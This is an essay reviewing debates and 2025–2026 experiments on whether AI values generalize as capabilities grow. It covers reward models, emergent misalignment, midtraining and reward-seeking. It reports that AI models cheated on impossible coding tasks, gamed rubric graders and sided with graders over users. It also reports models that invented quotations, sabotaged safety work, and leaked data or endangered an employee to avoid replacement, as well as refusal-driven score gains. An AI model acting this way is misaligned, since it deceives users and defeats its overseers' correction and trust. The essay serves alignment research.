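Even if the theory succeeded, more work would remain. Soares illustrates this with an AI meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond, which is carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice, is about as simple as physical concepts get, and the AI doesn't have to stop, accept correction or understand ethics. Yet Soares wrote in 2022 that nobody had much idea how to build it. Trainers could reward a system for making diamond-like things in many settings, and it might become very good at that.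 But he expects it to pursue something else after a large gain in capability, as humans did when they invented birth control.

The diamond example avoids every difficulty about the nature of human values. Any competent chemist, human or alien, would have the concept of diamond, and so would the system. But if the system's sensors were reliable throughout training, "make diamond" and "make the sensors register diamond" would have earned the same reward, and understanding the difference wouldn't make the system prefer to make diamond. So convergent concepts alone don't refute premise 4.

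Retargeting the search is an attempt to connect a system's planner to its concept of the intended goal. The diamond problem would be a good test of it. If developers could find the planner and the system's concept of diamond, they could connect the two and see whether the system kept making diamonds as it became more capable. Soares supports interpretability research but is sceptical of all three conditions he thinks it needs to solve the problem: that the tools still work on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, that the system happens to be easy to aim, and that people understand it deeply enough to aim it.

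### Goals that improve with the world model

Cannell's more general reply to the sharp left turn is that capabilities generalize because they draw on the system's world model. Any good goal also has to refer to things in that model, so when the model improves, the goal should benefit too. Suppose a medical AI aims to keep patients healthy. If it learns about a disease that didn't exist during its training, its idea of health will cover that disease, and the AI will try to cure it without further instruction.

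Cannell's point is a good answer to the worry that a goal will stop working in unfamiliar situations. But a better world model would help a wrong goal equally. If the AI had instead learned to make patients report that they feel healthy, a better world model would show it new ways to get those reports. Premise 4 is about which goal the system gets, and Cannell's point only addresses how far a goal extends once the system has it.

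When another commenter pressed him on this, Cannell agreed that a better world model doesn't guarantee better goals. The system also needs a way to locate the concepts its goal should refer to, and he called this the core problem of alignment for neural networks. He thinks the human brain had to solve the same problem and that researchers can learn from how it did.

Cannell also argues that alignment has its own attractor, empowerment, which roughly means having many options open. An AI that tried to empower people would help them whatever their goals were, so it wouldn't need a complete concept of human values. But an AI can also seek empowerment for itself, and Cannell says the pessimists' argument would be more plausible if it claimed that this selfish kind is the stronger attractor. An AI that keeps its own options open has a reason to avoid being switched off, which is the same incentive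 that Soares and Yudkowsky expect to weaken trained habits.

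## The case that values generalize further than capabilities

People often have firm opinions about things that nobody can do yet. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes says that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is against making one. He uses this to explain the optimists' position that if people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about situations far beyond anyone's present abilities.

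Millidge's version of the argument, from May 2024, began with a passing remark in a paper on training language models with human feedback. Developers who train this way often use a reward model, which scores answers, to train a policy, which produces them. The remark was that reward models usually generalize better than policies. Millidge gives five reasons to expect the same of judging outcomes and bringing them about:

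1. Reward models are often small and need little training compared with the models they score.
2. A system that is unsure how good something is can assume the worst and avoid it. No rule that simple helps a system that is unsure how to do something.
3. Judging a result is usually easier than producing it.
4. People rarely mistake bad situations for good ones. Most of their problems come from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it.
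5. Young children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they can bring it about.

Millidge adds that language models need almost no extra training to learn human values, because they learn to predict what people write and people love to discuss their values.

### Judging and producing

Suppose a school has to fit 60 exams into 15 time slots so that no pupil has two at once. There are 15⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁷⁰, possible timetables, and finding one that works may take a long search. Checking a timetable is easy because there are only 1,770 pairs of exams, and a clerk only has to confirm that no pupil is taking both exams in any pair that shares a slot.

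Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the difference in difficulty between checking and producing to explain why reward models are worth training. In principle, a developer could train the policy directly on people's preferences, and passing the data through a reward model can only lose information. But where checking is easier than producing, a simple reward model is enough, and simple models are easy to learn. Reinforcement learning can then limit its search to policies that score best under some simple reward model. This supports Millidge's argument, but only for problems where checking is easier.

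Now suppose the school asks an AI to redesign 12 years of teaching so that its pupils will lead better lives. The head teacher can read the whole plan and still not know whether it will work. She would probably recognize a good life, but the plan only describes lessons. Predicting their effects takes much the same understanding of children and society as writing the plan did. Millidge compares judging a situation with finding a way to bring it about, but supervisors usually see only the proposed actions, so they have to predict the situation before they can judge it.

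Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, describes this difficulty in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). A system more intelligent than its supervisors may do things too complex for them to follow, with flaws too subtle to catch. They would then have no reliable judgments to train it on. Hubinger thought the models of 2025 had not reached this point. People sometimes needed AI help to review a long record of a model's work, but only because of its length.

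### Reward models outside their training data

Millidge is right that the scoring part of a reward model can be tiny. A language model with 8 billion parameters might represent a piece of text as 4,096 numbers, and a layer that turns those numbers into a score needs only about 4,096 more parameters. A layer this small is enough because the rest of the model already represents what the text means, which suggests that quality is easy to compute from a good world model. But because the layer relies on those numbers, a reward model can't detect differences that the underlying model doesn't represent.

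Small reward models can do very well on questions like those they trained on. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 models on picking the best of several answers, mostly to new questions from real users. Scores were about 20 percentage points lower than on the previous version of the test. But the top model scored 84.1% with only 8 billion parameters, beating general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. It scored 96.7% on safety questions.

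The same model did much worse in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026), which tested it on records of AI agents using software tools. In the safety part, it had to choose between a record in which the agent dealt properly with a risky request and one in which it didn't. It was right 53.9% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. With only 51 pairs, this figure could easily be off by seven points, but that is far too little to explain the fall from 96.7%. GPT-5 scored 84.8% on the same pairs, so a good judge could get most of them right.

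Longer records were harder for every kind of judge. Accuracy was fairly stable up to about 4,000 tokens but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Some favoured agents that had used tools unnecessarily, apparently mistaking activity for helpfulness. Others overlooked a safety violation at the end of a record because everything before it had gone well.

Reward models can also learn the wrong lesson from correct data, as the CoinRun agent did. In the mathematics part of one popular benchmark, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every incorrect one under a heading. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats and found that a reward model's accuracy could drop from over 95% to 73%. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, even to kinds of change it had not been trained on.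 On one set of difficult conversations, the training cut the loss of accuracy from 16.6 points to 8.7.

Good results on a standard benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of good performance elsewhere. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) reports that ten reward models ranked quite differently on a wide range of open-ended questions than on traditional tests.

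Evidence from mathematics is more favorable to Millidge. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two kinds of critics, models that estimate how much reward a policy will earn. One kind gives a number immediately, while the other reasons in text first. The reasoning critic was only modestly more accurate on familiar problems, but on much harder competition problems its error was less than half the other critic's. Some ways of judging evidently hold up far better than others when the problems change, though predicting success in mathematics is very different from judging what is good for people.

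Together, these results count against the idea that reward models are already robust. They are weaker evidence about Millidge's comparison, because none of the tests measured how much the policies' own skill fell on the same new material. An agent could fail most long tasks while its judge still evaluates 60% of them correctly.

### When the policy exploits its judge

A reward model also has to stay reliable while a policy learns to exploit its errors. A rare error hardly affects an ordinary test score, but in training the policy learns to repeat the behavior that the error rewards, as with the flawed judge described earlier. Millidge acknowledges this danger, especially if nothing limits how far the policy can change and the policy is much more powerful than the reward model.

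*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with medical questions. A checker compared each answer with a list of criteria, such as facts the answer should mention, and the policy earned a reward for every criterion it met. Three stronger models checked the same answers without affecting the training. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a more accurate checker, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

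The better checker didn't solve the whole problem, because the lists were incomplete. They mostly rewarded answers for including things, and the trained policy's answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such failures, notes that judges without the lists preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions. It also reports that the accuracy of 18 judges ranged from about 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria.

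But a flaw in a judge doesn't always lead to exploitation. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies never exploited two of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw exploitation only on hard problems, and none in control runs where they had not first taught the policy the tricks. A policy has to find a flaw before it can exploit it, and more capable policies will presumably find more flaws, so judges have to keep improving as the policies do.

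### Caution

Millidge argues that a cautious system can avoid whatever it can't evaluate. Suppose an AI estimates that one plan is worth 10 points, give or take 2, and another is worth 15, give or take 10. If it subtracts the uncertainty from each estimate, the plans score 8 and 5, so it picks the safer one. It could also ask a person. A system that is unsure how to build a bridge gains much less from being cautious, since it still has to find a design that works.

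But this only protects against mistakes the system suspects it might be making. If it values a terrible plan at 20 points, give or take 1, the plan still scores 19 at the low end and wins. The judges that did worse than chance on long records may have had this problem. A confused judge would be right about half the time, so doing worse suggests that something misled them, unless the samples were too small to tell. A system misled in this way has no particular reason to slow down or ask for help.

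Millidge says caution also has a drawback, because an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar can't explore. A company that wants new drugs or new mathematics will push its AI to take more risks. A system can also learn to look cautious because looking cautious is rewarded. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward depended on surface features of its answers and didn't penalize it for refusing to commit. The model learned to write long answers full of citations and jargon that never reached a conclusion, and its accuracy fell.

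### Knowing what is good and wanting it

Millidge's claim that people rarely misjudge situations is difficult to test. Byrnes offers an apparent counterexample. Some governments choose to keep funding research on dangerous viruses, though he thinks the risk of leaks far outweighs the benefits. Millidge might answer that these governments know a pandemic would be bad and have only misjudged how likely one is. Counting bad predictions as failures of capability would preserve his claim, but it would also mean that judging a plan well depends on capability.

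People also judge their lives by their own values, so it would be surprising if they often went wrong by that standard, whereas an AI has to match someone else's values. The example of children has the same problem. A two-year-old who grabs another child's toy knows exactly what she wants, but her parents want something different. Her behaviour shows that goals can be clear, and extend to new situations, before the skill to achieve them develops, but not that an upbringing reliably produces the goals the parents intended.

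A language model trained on text by both kind people and swindlers learns to predict what either would write, so something else has to determine which of them it acts like. A reward can help, but it depends on what the system does, so the system can still earn full reward for an action it knows is wrong if it also knows that the judge won't notice. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how developers would instil values in a system that acts partly on plans and partly on habit.

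Even so, learning from text has given developers a much better start than many expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* recalls that in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that pretraining gives models humanlike motivations as well as an understanding of people. If he is right, developers can strengthen good motives that are already there instead of creating them from scratch.

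### Alignment by default

By late 2025, some researchers thought that experience with language models had largely settled the question. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organizations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) that models were already starting to do what their developers intended. As companies applied more reinforcement learning, the models became more capable without becoming ruthless. In one test, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers, but it almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged it.

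Garriga-Alonso thinks models learn what is good from pretraining, and that a little further training makes them tend to act on it. In Soares's terms, good values would be an attractor of their own. Each aligned model could help supervise the next, and a model with good values would try to keep them as it became more capable. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

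Many commenters on the essay thought its description didn't match the models they knew. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document it couldn't read. ChatGPT made some up, and when the commenter insisted on real ones, it made up more. Another commenter cited Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even though it had been told to say if a task couldn't be done. Garriga-Alonso saw the invented quotations mainly as a reliability problem, though he said they changed his mind a little.

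He also pointed out that models that cheat usually admit, when asked, that they cheated and that it was wrong. He found this reassuring because companies can have such models monitor themselves. These admissions support Millidge's point about judging, since the models recognize bad conduct, but they also support the critics, since recognizing it didn't stop the models from cheating.

Another commenter applied premise 4 to systems that keep learning, arguing that nothing would correct a drift in their values. Garriga-Alonso agreed that this was an open question, because nobody had yet tested such systems. He guessed that if a model wrote its own training data, the data would include instructions to stay good.

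Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned, and says that choosing between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical person would be a close call. But he worries that people have so far met only the easy cases, in which bad behaviour shows up in tests or in the model's written reasoning. He is most concerned about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, where a system does better by gathering money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance of such training leading to catastrophe at 20% to 25%, and in late 2025 he thought hardly any of it had happened yet.

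A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* replied that today's systems do provide evidence about the hard cases, because they show that intelligence needn't look like ruthless optimization. The commenter argued that models start out benign and that reinforcement learning selects only weakly for bad motives, so it would take a lot of selection to produce them. This is a reasonable inference from how models were trained in 2025, but it becomes weaker as companies train models for longer on tasks that reward seeking power.

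Garriga-Alonso's confidence also depends on people being able to learn from failures. He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage, so he thinks developers can get alignment wrong many times and still fix it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that safeguards can improve along with the models. But he added that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because the models aren't yet superhuman.

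### Supervision and autonomy

Byrnes traces much of the dispute to different assumptions about how people will use AI. Optimists such as Millidge and Pope tend to imagine people working closely with the system, so someone can say what they want whenever it finds a new option or way of thinking. Pessimists imagine a system that generates, tests and builds on its own ideas for a long time with little human involvement. By the time anyone looks, it may be choosing among options that its training never covered.

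The two sides also tend to mean different things by "generalizes further". Optimists usually compare traits that a system already has, while pessimists ask what training produces. Both can be right about the same system. For example, an assistant that wants to please people may keep wanting to in every situation it meets, even when its makers wanted it to tell an unwelcome truth.

Close supervision makes that kind of mismatch easier to fix. When a supervisor notices the assistant avoiding an unwelcome truth, they can correct it, much as a few levels with randomly placed coins corrected the CoinRun agent. An assistant that works alone for months may face thousands of unwelcome truths with no one to correct it when it avoids them.

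Byrnes thinks optimists are right about how people used AI in early 2025, when he was writing, but wrong to expect that pattern to last. He also sees a problem with relying on AI to solve alignment first. An AI that made researchers 50% more productive could remain a tool, but one that made them ten times as productive would probably have to work independently, and AI that works independently is what they need to make safe. Supervisors may also come to depend on the AI's explanations. If it understands a subject far better than they do, it has to choose which facts and comparisons to show them, and those choices can determine what they approve.

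Byrnes is less sure whether good motives would survive long independent work. A system might apply its inventiveness only to the task it was given, such as designing a protein, and never to finding strange new ways of satisfying its own drives. Soares doubts this because he thinks open-ended research requires a system to reflect on its own thinking, which will eventually change how it understands its goals. Byrnes regards the question as open, but he mentions a way to avoid predicting the outcome. Developers could give AI systems human-like social and moral drives and accept whatever those systems come to value, much as people already leave the future to their children without knowing what they will want. He doesn't think current training gives AI systems such drives.

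By late 2026, AI use was between the two pictures. OpenAI's figures showed that people still chose the tasks, but agents could often finish several hours' worth of work without help. A researcher who gives ten agents a four-hour task each gets back 40 hours' worth of work and can't check all of it as closely as work they did themselves.

Other models could do the checking, but the judges that Wang and colleagues tested became less accurate as the records got longer. Automated supervision may therefore weaken just as agents start to work alone for longer. Those judges were available by early 2026, and better ones may already exist. If judges improve faster than tasks lengthen, the optimists' assumption could hold even for agents that work alone for days.

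An agent can work alone for eight hours and still pursue a goal that someone set that morning, using methods it learned in training, so longer tasks aren't enough to make the pessimists' picture accurate. Byrnes is mainly concerned with systems that keep what they discover and build on it for months or years. Good behaviour on a day's work is encouraging evidence about such systems, but it can't show how their goals would hold up after their own discoveries had changed what they could do.

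## Experiments on how trained values generalize

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after training models to write code with security holes, and called it emergent misalignment. Models in this and similar studies went on to give harmful advice, deceive people and sabotage safety research, according to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026).

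Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect themselves by fine-tuning a model, or training it further, on inaccurate and unsafe medical answers. On scales from 0 to 1, its scores on two health tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30, as they intended. Its scores on three tests of general good conduct, unrelated to health, fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27, a slightly larger drop on average.

### Characters a model can play

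In 2026 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that later training selects and refines one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. On this account, training a model on unsafe medical answers strengthens a careless or malicious character, because such a character would write them. The model then also answers questions about money, code or politics as that character would.

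Studies of models' internal activations support this. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found activation patterns that corresponded to toxic characters. When they strengthened those patterns, the model misbehaved on a wide range of tasks. Tom Dupré la Tour found other patterns, linked to explaining things and giving advice, that became weaker when a model was trained on bad advice. Reactivating them could make the model behave well again.

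If values depend on a few shared traits, they can generalize far, as Millidge expects. Emergent misalignment is hard to explain if a model memorizes a separate rule for each situation. But emergent misalignment gives no reason to think that values tend towards the intended ones, because the same mechanism can spread good or bad character, depending on the data. The goal is still a free parameter in the sense of premise 4, though a small amount of data in one field may set it for many others.

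It isn't clear how few these traits are. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests of alignment. If a single trait explained all the results, a model that did well on one test would do well on the rest. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107. Shuffled scores gave between −0.019 and 0.029, so this is more than chance, but it fell to 0.063 after they controlled for general capability. Even two tests of cheating to get a high score didn't correlate strongly with each other. Some of the variation between these models comes from shared traits, but most of it seems specific to particular tests.

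### Rewarding good traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues then asked whether good behaviour would spread as bad behaviour had. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, and had a language model write realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure. The conversations covered 12 fields, such as medicine, law and engineering, and each came with criteria for grading the reply. In one example, a user who is about to stop taking a sedative while alone at home asks only for calm films to watch. An ordinary model suggested films, but one given the new training first warned that stopping suddenly could cause seizures and urged the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist.

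The main experiment trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. The first had ordinary reinforcement learning. For the second, the researchers replaced 5% of the ordinary data with the new conversations and rewarded good replies to them. On fresh conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.406 and the second scored 0.607.

The researchers also used 53 outside tests, mostly built for other purposes. The second model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

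A stricter version of the experiment used only conversations about health. The resulting model scored higher than the ordinary one on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health and significantly lower on one. Its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Some of its scores follow, and higher numbers mean better behaviour.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
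| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

Medical conversations have little obvious connection to cheating at programming, so the model must have learned something more general than how to talk to patients. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health tests.

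In another control, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the 15 traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The pressure on the model's values therefore came from criteria that people had deliberately chosen to promote good conduct, as premise 4 assumes. But the Goodfire essay argued that such pressure has to be precise, and here a rather small amount of it in a single field had broad effects.

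Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the alignment tests, the model trained with trait rewards refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. Refusal is often the right answer on these tests. On questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.11. However, seven of the 20 tests measured the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and it was close to zero for scheming and for deception in written reasoning. In those two areas, which matter a great deal to the argument, the model seems to have improved mostly by refusing more often.

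The trait-trained model was also far from reliable. In a separate analysis of how easy the models were to monitor, it misbehaved in 67.8% of cases on a test of deceptive tool use, down from 91.3%. On impossible coding tasks, it misbehaved in 47.3% of cases, barely lower than the ordinary model's 49.7%.

### Resistance to harmful training

A value might generalize well to new subjects and still be easy to dislodge. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this first with prompts. On five health tests, telling the ordinary model to act as a bad medical adviser cut its average score from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that asked for careful advice improved both models by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not become less responsive to prompts in general.

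They then fine-tuned the trait-trained model on the bad medical answers that had done so much damage in the first experiment. Its health scores still fell by 0.31 and 0.21, but its scores on the three general tests fell by only 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16. The model learned to give bad medical advice without behaving much worse in other respects.

The model that deteriorated more in the first experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the trait conversations made the difference. Any kind of reinforcement learning might entrench whatever character a model already has. That would help developers who had instilled good values but cause trouble for those who had accidentally instilled bad ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues themselves warn that training could lock in unwanted characters.

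### Cheese and what it stands for

The criteria in the trait experiments distinguished good conduct from bad, but developers often have data that fits several values equally well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which value a model learns from such data. A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave, and midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In that stage, they trained models to predict a large collection of invented documents that discussed the spec and the reasons behind it.

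Their simplest experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model. The documents for one copy attributed a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, while those for the other attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

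This result clearly demonstrates, in a language model, the freedom that premise 4 describes. The fine-tuning data fitted both values, and something outside that data determined which one the model learned. The result also shows that developers can sometimes choose in advance which value the model learns. Like the random coin positions in CoinRun, the documents supplied information that the main training data lacked, but they explained the intended goal instead of adding cases that revealed it.

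Li and colleagues also tested a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. Without the new training, one model took harmful action in 68% of cases and another in 54%. After midtraining and fine-tuning, the rates were 5% and 7%. Fine-tuning alone, on ordinary conversations with written reasoning, reduced them to 48% and 14%.

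The fine-tuning consisted of single exchanges, so the format of a long task with tools was new to the models, but they had already seen the subject in the midtraining documents. Those documents discussed how fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and they drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Fine-tuning alone also matched the combined method in one of the two models when it used enough examples with written reasoning, up to 80,000.

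Explaining the rules reduced one kind of failure more than adding subrules did. Some models trained on a bare list of rules reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harm, which one model did in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons for each rule cut this to 2%, while adding detailed subrules of the same total length cut it to 12%. *Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published in the same month, reached a similar conclusion. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, documents that explained the reasons for good conduct improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations more than demonstrations alone did, and some of the benefit remained after later reinforcement learning. Both results somewhat support the hope that developers can attach a model's goals to moral concepts it already has.

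### Undoing it with 164 examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions in which this method fails. In their invented world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter that shares work fairly and never mentions price. They midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one policy or the other. Then they fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 examples in which both policies picked the same crew.

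When the policies later disagreed, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The result matches that of the cheese experiment at a much larger scale. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite policy, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

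Only those 164 fine-tuning examples could favour either policy, since the other 98% gave no information about which was right. In CoinRun, the same small share of revealing levels was enough to produce the intended goal, but here it overturned an intended goal. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which a tenth of the examples favoured each policy and the rest fitted both. Even this balanced conflict weakened whatever the model had learned in midtraining.

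Adding the 164 contrary examples changed what the charter model did, but it still knew the charter as well as before and endorsed it about as often. Both versions would have passed a test that only asked models about their values.

Midtraining also did not reliably fill gaps in good fine-tuning data. The charter has seven clauses. When fine-tuning correctly demonstrated five of them, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases after charter midtraining, compared with 19% without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. In another experiment, models were trained on text about a fictitious version of Python that required two semicolons at the end of every line, among other unusual rules. Fine-tuning on four of its rules made the models less likely to follow four others that appeared only in that text.

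Reinforcement learning further narrowed the difference between midtrained and other models. With ordinary fine-tuning, charter midtraining raised one model's rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points. With reinforcement learning on tasks that fitted both policies, and without written reasoning, it raised the rate by only 8 points. When the researchers allowed written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

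Most of these results come from a single training run in an invented setting, and Baines and colleagues expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. Still, the results suggest how the pressures described in premise 4 combine. A goal from earlier training can survive if later training does not favour one goal over another, but it may be overridden if the later rewards favour a different goal consistently, even if only slightly.

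### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents evidence that they can. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, studied reward-seeking. They count a model as reward-seeking if it forms a view of what its grader wants and acts on it, whether it values high scores for themselves or as a means to something else.

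This is different from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but doesn't, because the grader would probably catch it. The model behaves as its designers wanted, but for a reason they didn't want. Conversely, a well-known game-playing program reward-hacked by steering a boat in circles to collect points, even though it had no concept of a reward.

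Good behaviour can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that cares about its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on matching sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the preferences were the other way round. If f is a kind of behaviour and D is the rival authority, the measure is

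grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and D doesn't − rate of f when D wants f and the grader doesn't.

A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that always obeyed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points.

They applied this to saved copies of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the run.

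The same trend appeared on questions with no moral content, such as which of two standard constructions to use in a program. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their preferences among those other authorities changed comparatively little, so the training had not merely made them more obedient to everyone. In one example the researchers selected, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

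The researchers tested the method on models whose inclinations they already knew. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes three models, each trained to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model favoured. Another model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

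This is the most direct evidence so far that ordinary training for capability can push a model's goals away from the intended ones, but it comes from one run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt didn't find the effect. A single attempt by one person can't settle whether the effect is general, and Olmo and o3 may differ in how long they trained, what they trained on or how much they had learned about graders.

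### Why varied training could make it worse

Training can strengthen a trait that the reward never measures. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with an equation that George Price introduced to describe how selection changes the frequency of genes. In its simplest form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z measures a trait in each attempt at a task, w is how strongly training favours that attempt, and a bar means an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to be favoured. Suppose that half of a model's attempts are correct, and that it reasons about the grader in 60% of the correct attempts and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall, half the attempts have this trait. If training reinforces only correct answers, the covariance is 0.05 and the average of w is 0.5, so the share with the trait rises by 0.1, to 60%. The reward depended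 only on whether the answers were right.

A perfect proof checker could therefore change a model's goals if models with certain goals produce more valid proofs. The equation doesn't determine which goals those are.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026). They report that it held up in tests on a range of models and reinforcement learning setups. *Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a simplified mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about rewards dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

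An invented example shows why. A model trains for 40 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds in it. The model has a separate skill for each task and a general strategy of working out what the grader wants, which starts with a millionth of the weight of any one skill. If all 40 rounds use the same task, that task's skill and the general strategy both double 40 times, so the general strategy still has a millionth of the skill's weight. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten tasks, each skill doubles only four times, while the general strategy still doubles 40 times and ends up with about 69,000 times the weight of any one skill.

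The example assumes that what the model learns about graders in one task carries over completely to the next. A commenter on *Physics of RL* observes that reward-seeking has an advantage only if transferring it to a new task works better than learning that task's local skills. Another commenter objects that arithmetic is also useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

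The same objection applies to good motives, because trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy and should gain from variety in the same way. It also starts out stronger in a model that has learned from helpful writing and has had training like that of Jagadeesh and colleagues. Suppose it begins a million times as strong as reward-seeking, but in one round out of 20 the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want. Reward-seeking then doubles in relative strength every 20 rounds and draws level after about 400. With half as many faulty rounds, this would take twice as long. In this example, variety favours both strategies over narrow skills, and which of the two becomes stronger depends on the flaws in the grading.

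If real training works similarly, premise 4 understates the problem. Training would pull a system's goal towards reward-seeking, which is the wrong goal, instead of leaving the goal as a free parameter. This pressure would come from the same source as the pressure towards skill. What a grader rewards is a fact about the world, and a system that gets it wrong loses reward, so premise 2 applies to knowledge of graders as much as to knowledge of bridges.

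Reward-seeking would also weaken the usual remedy for wrong goals, which is more varied training. Adding levels with randomly placed coins worked in CoinRun because an agent that ran to the end of those levels lost points. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader loses no points in any level. More varied training may therefore produce fewer models that learned a narrow trick and more that learned to satisfy the grader.

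MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. At about the time it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it should cheat, can reduce this spread. A model that cheats when told to is following instructions, so the reward no longer favours disobedience. Højmark and colleagues note that the technique can still lead to unwanted generalization.

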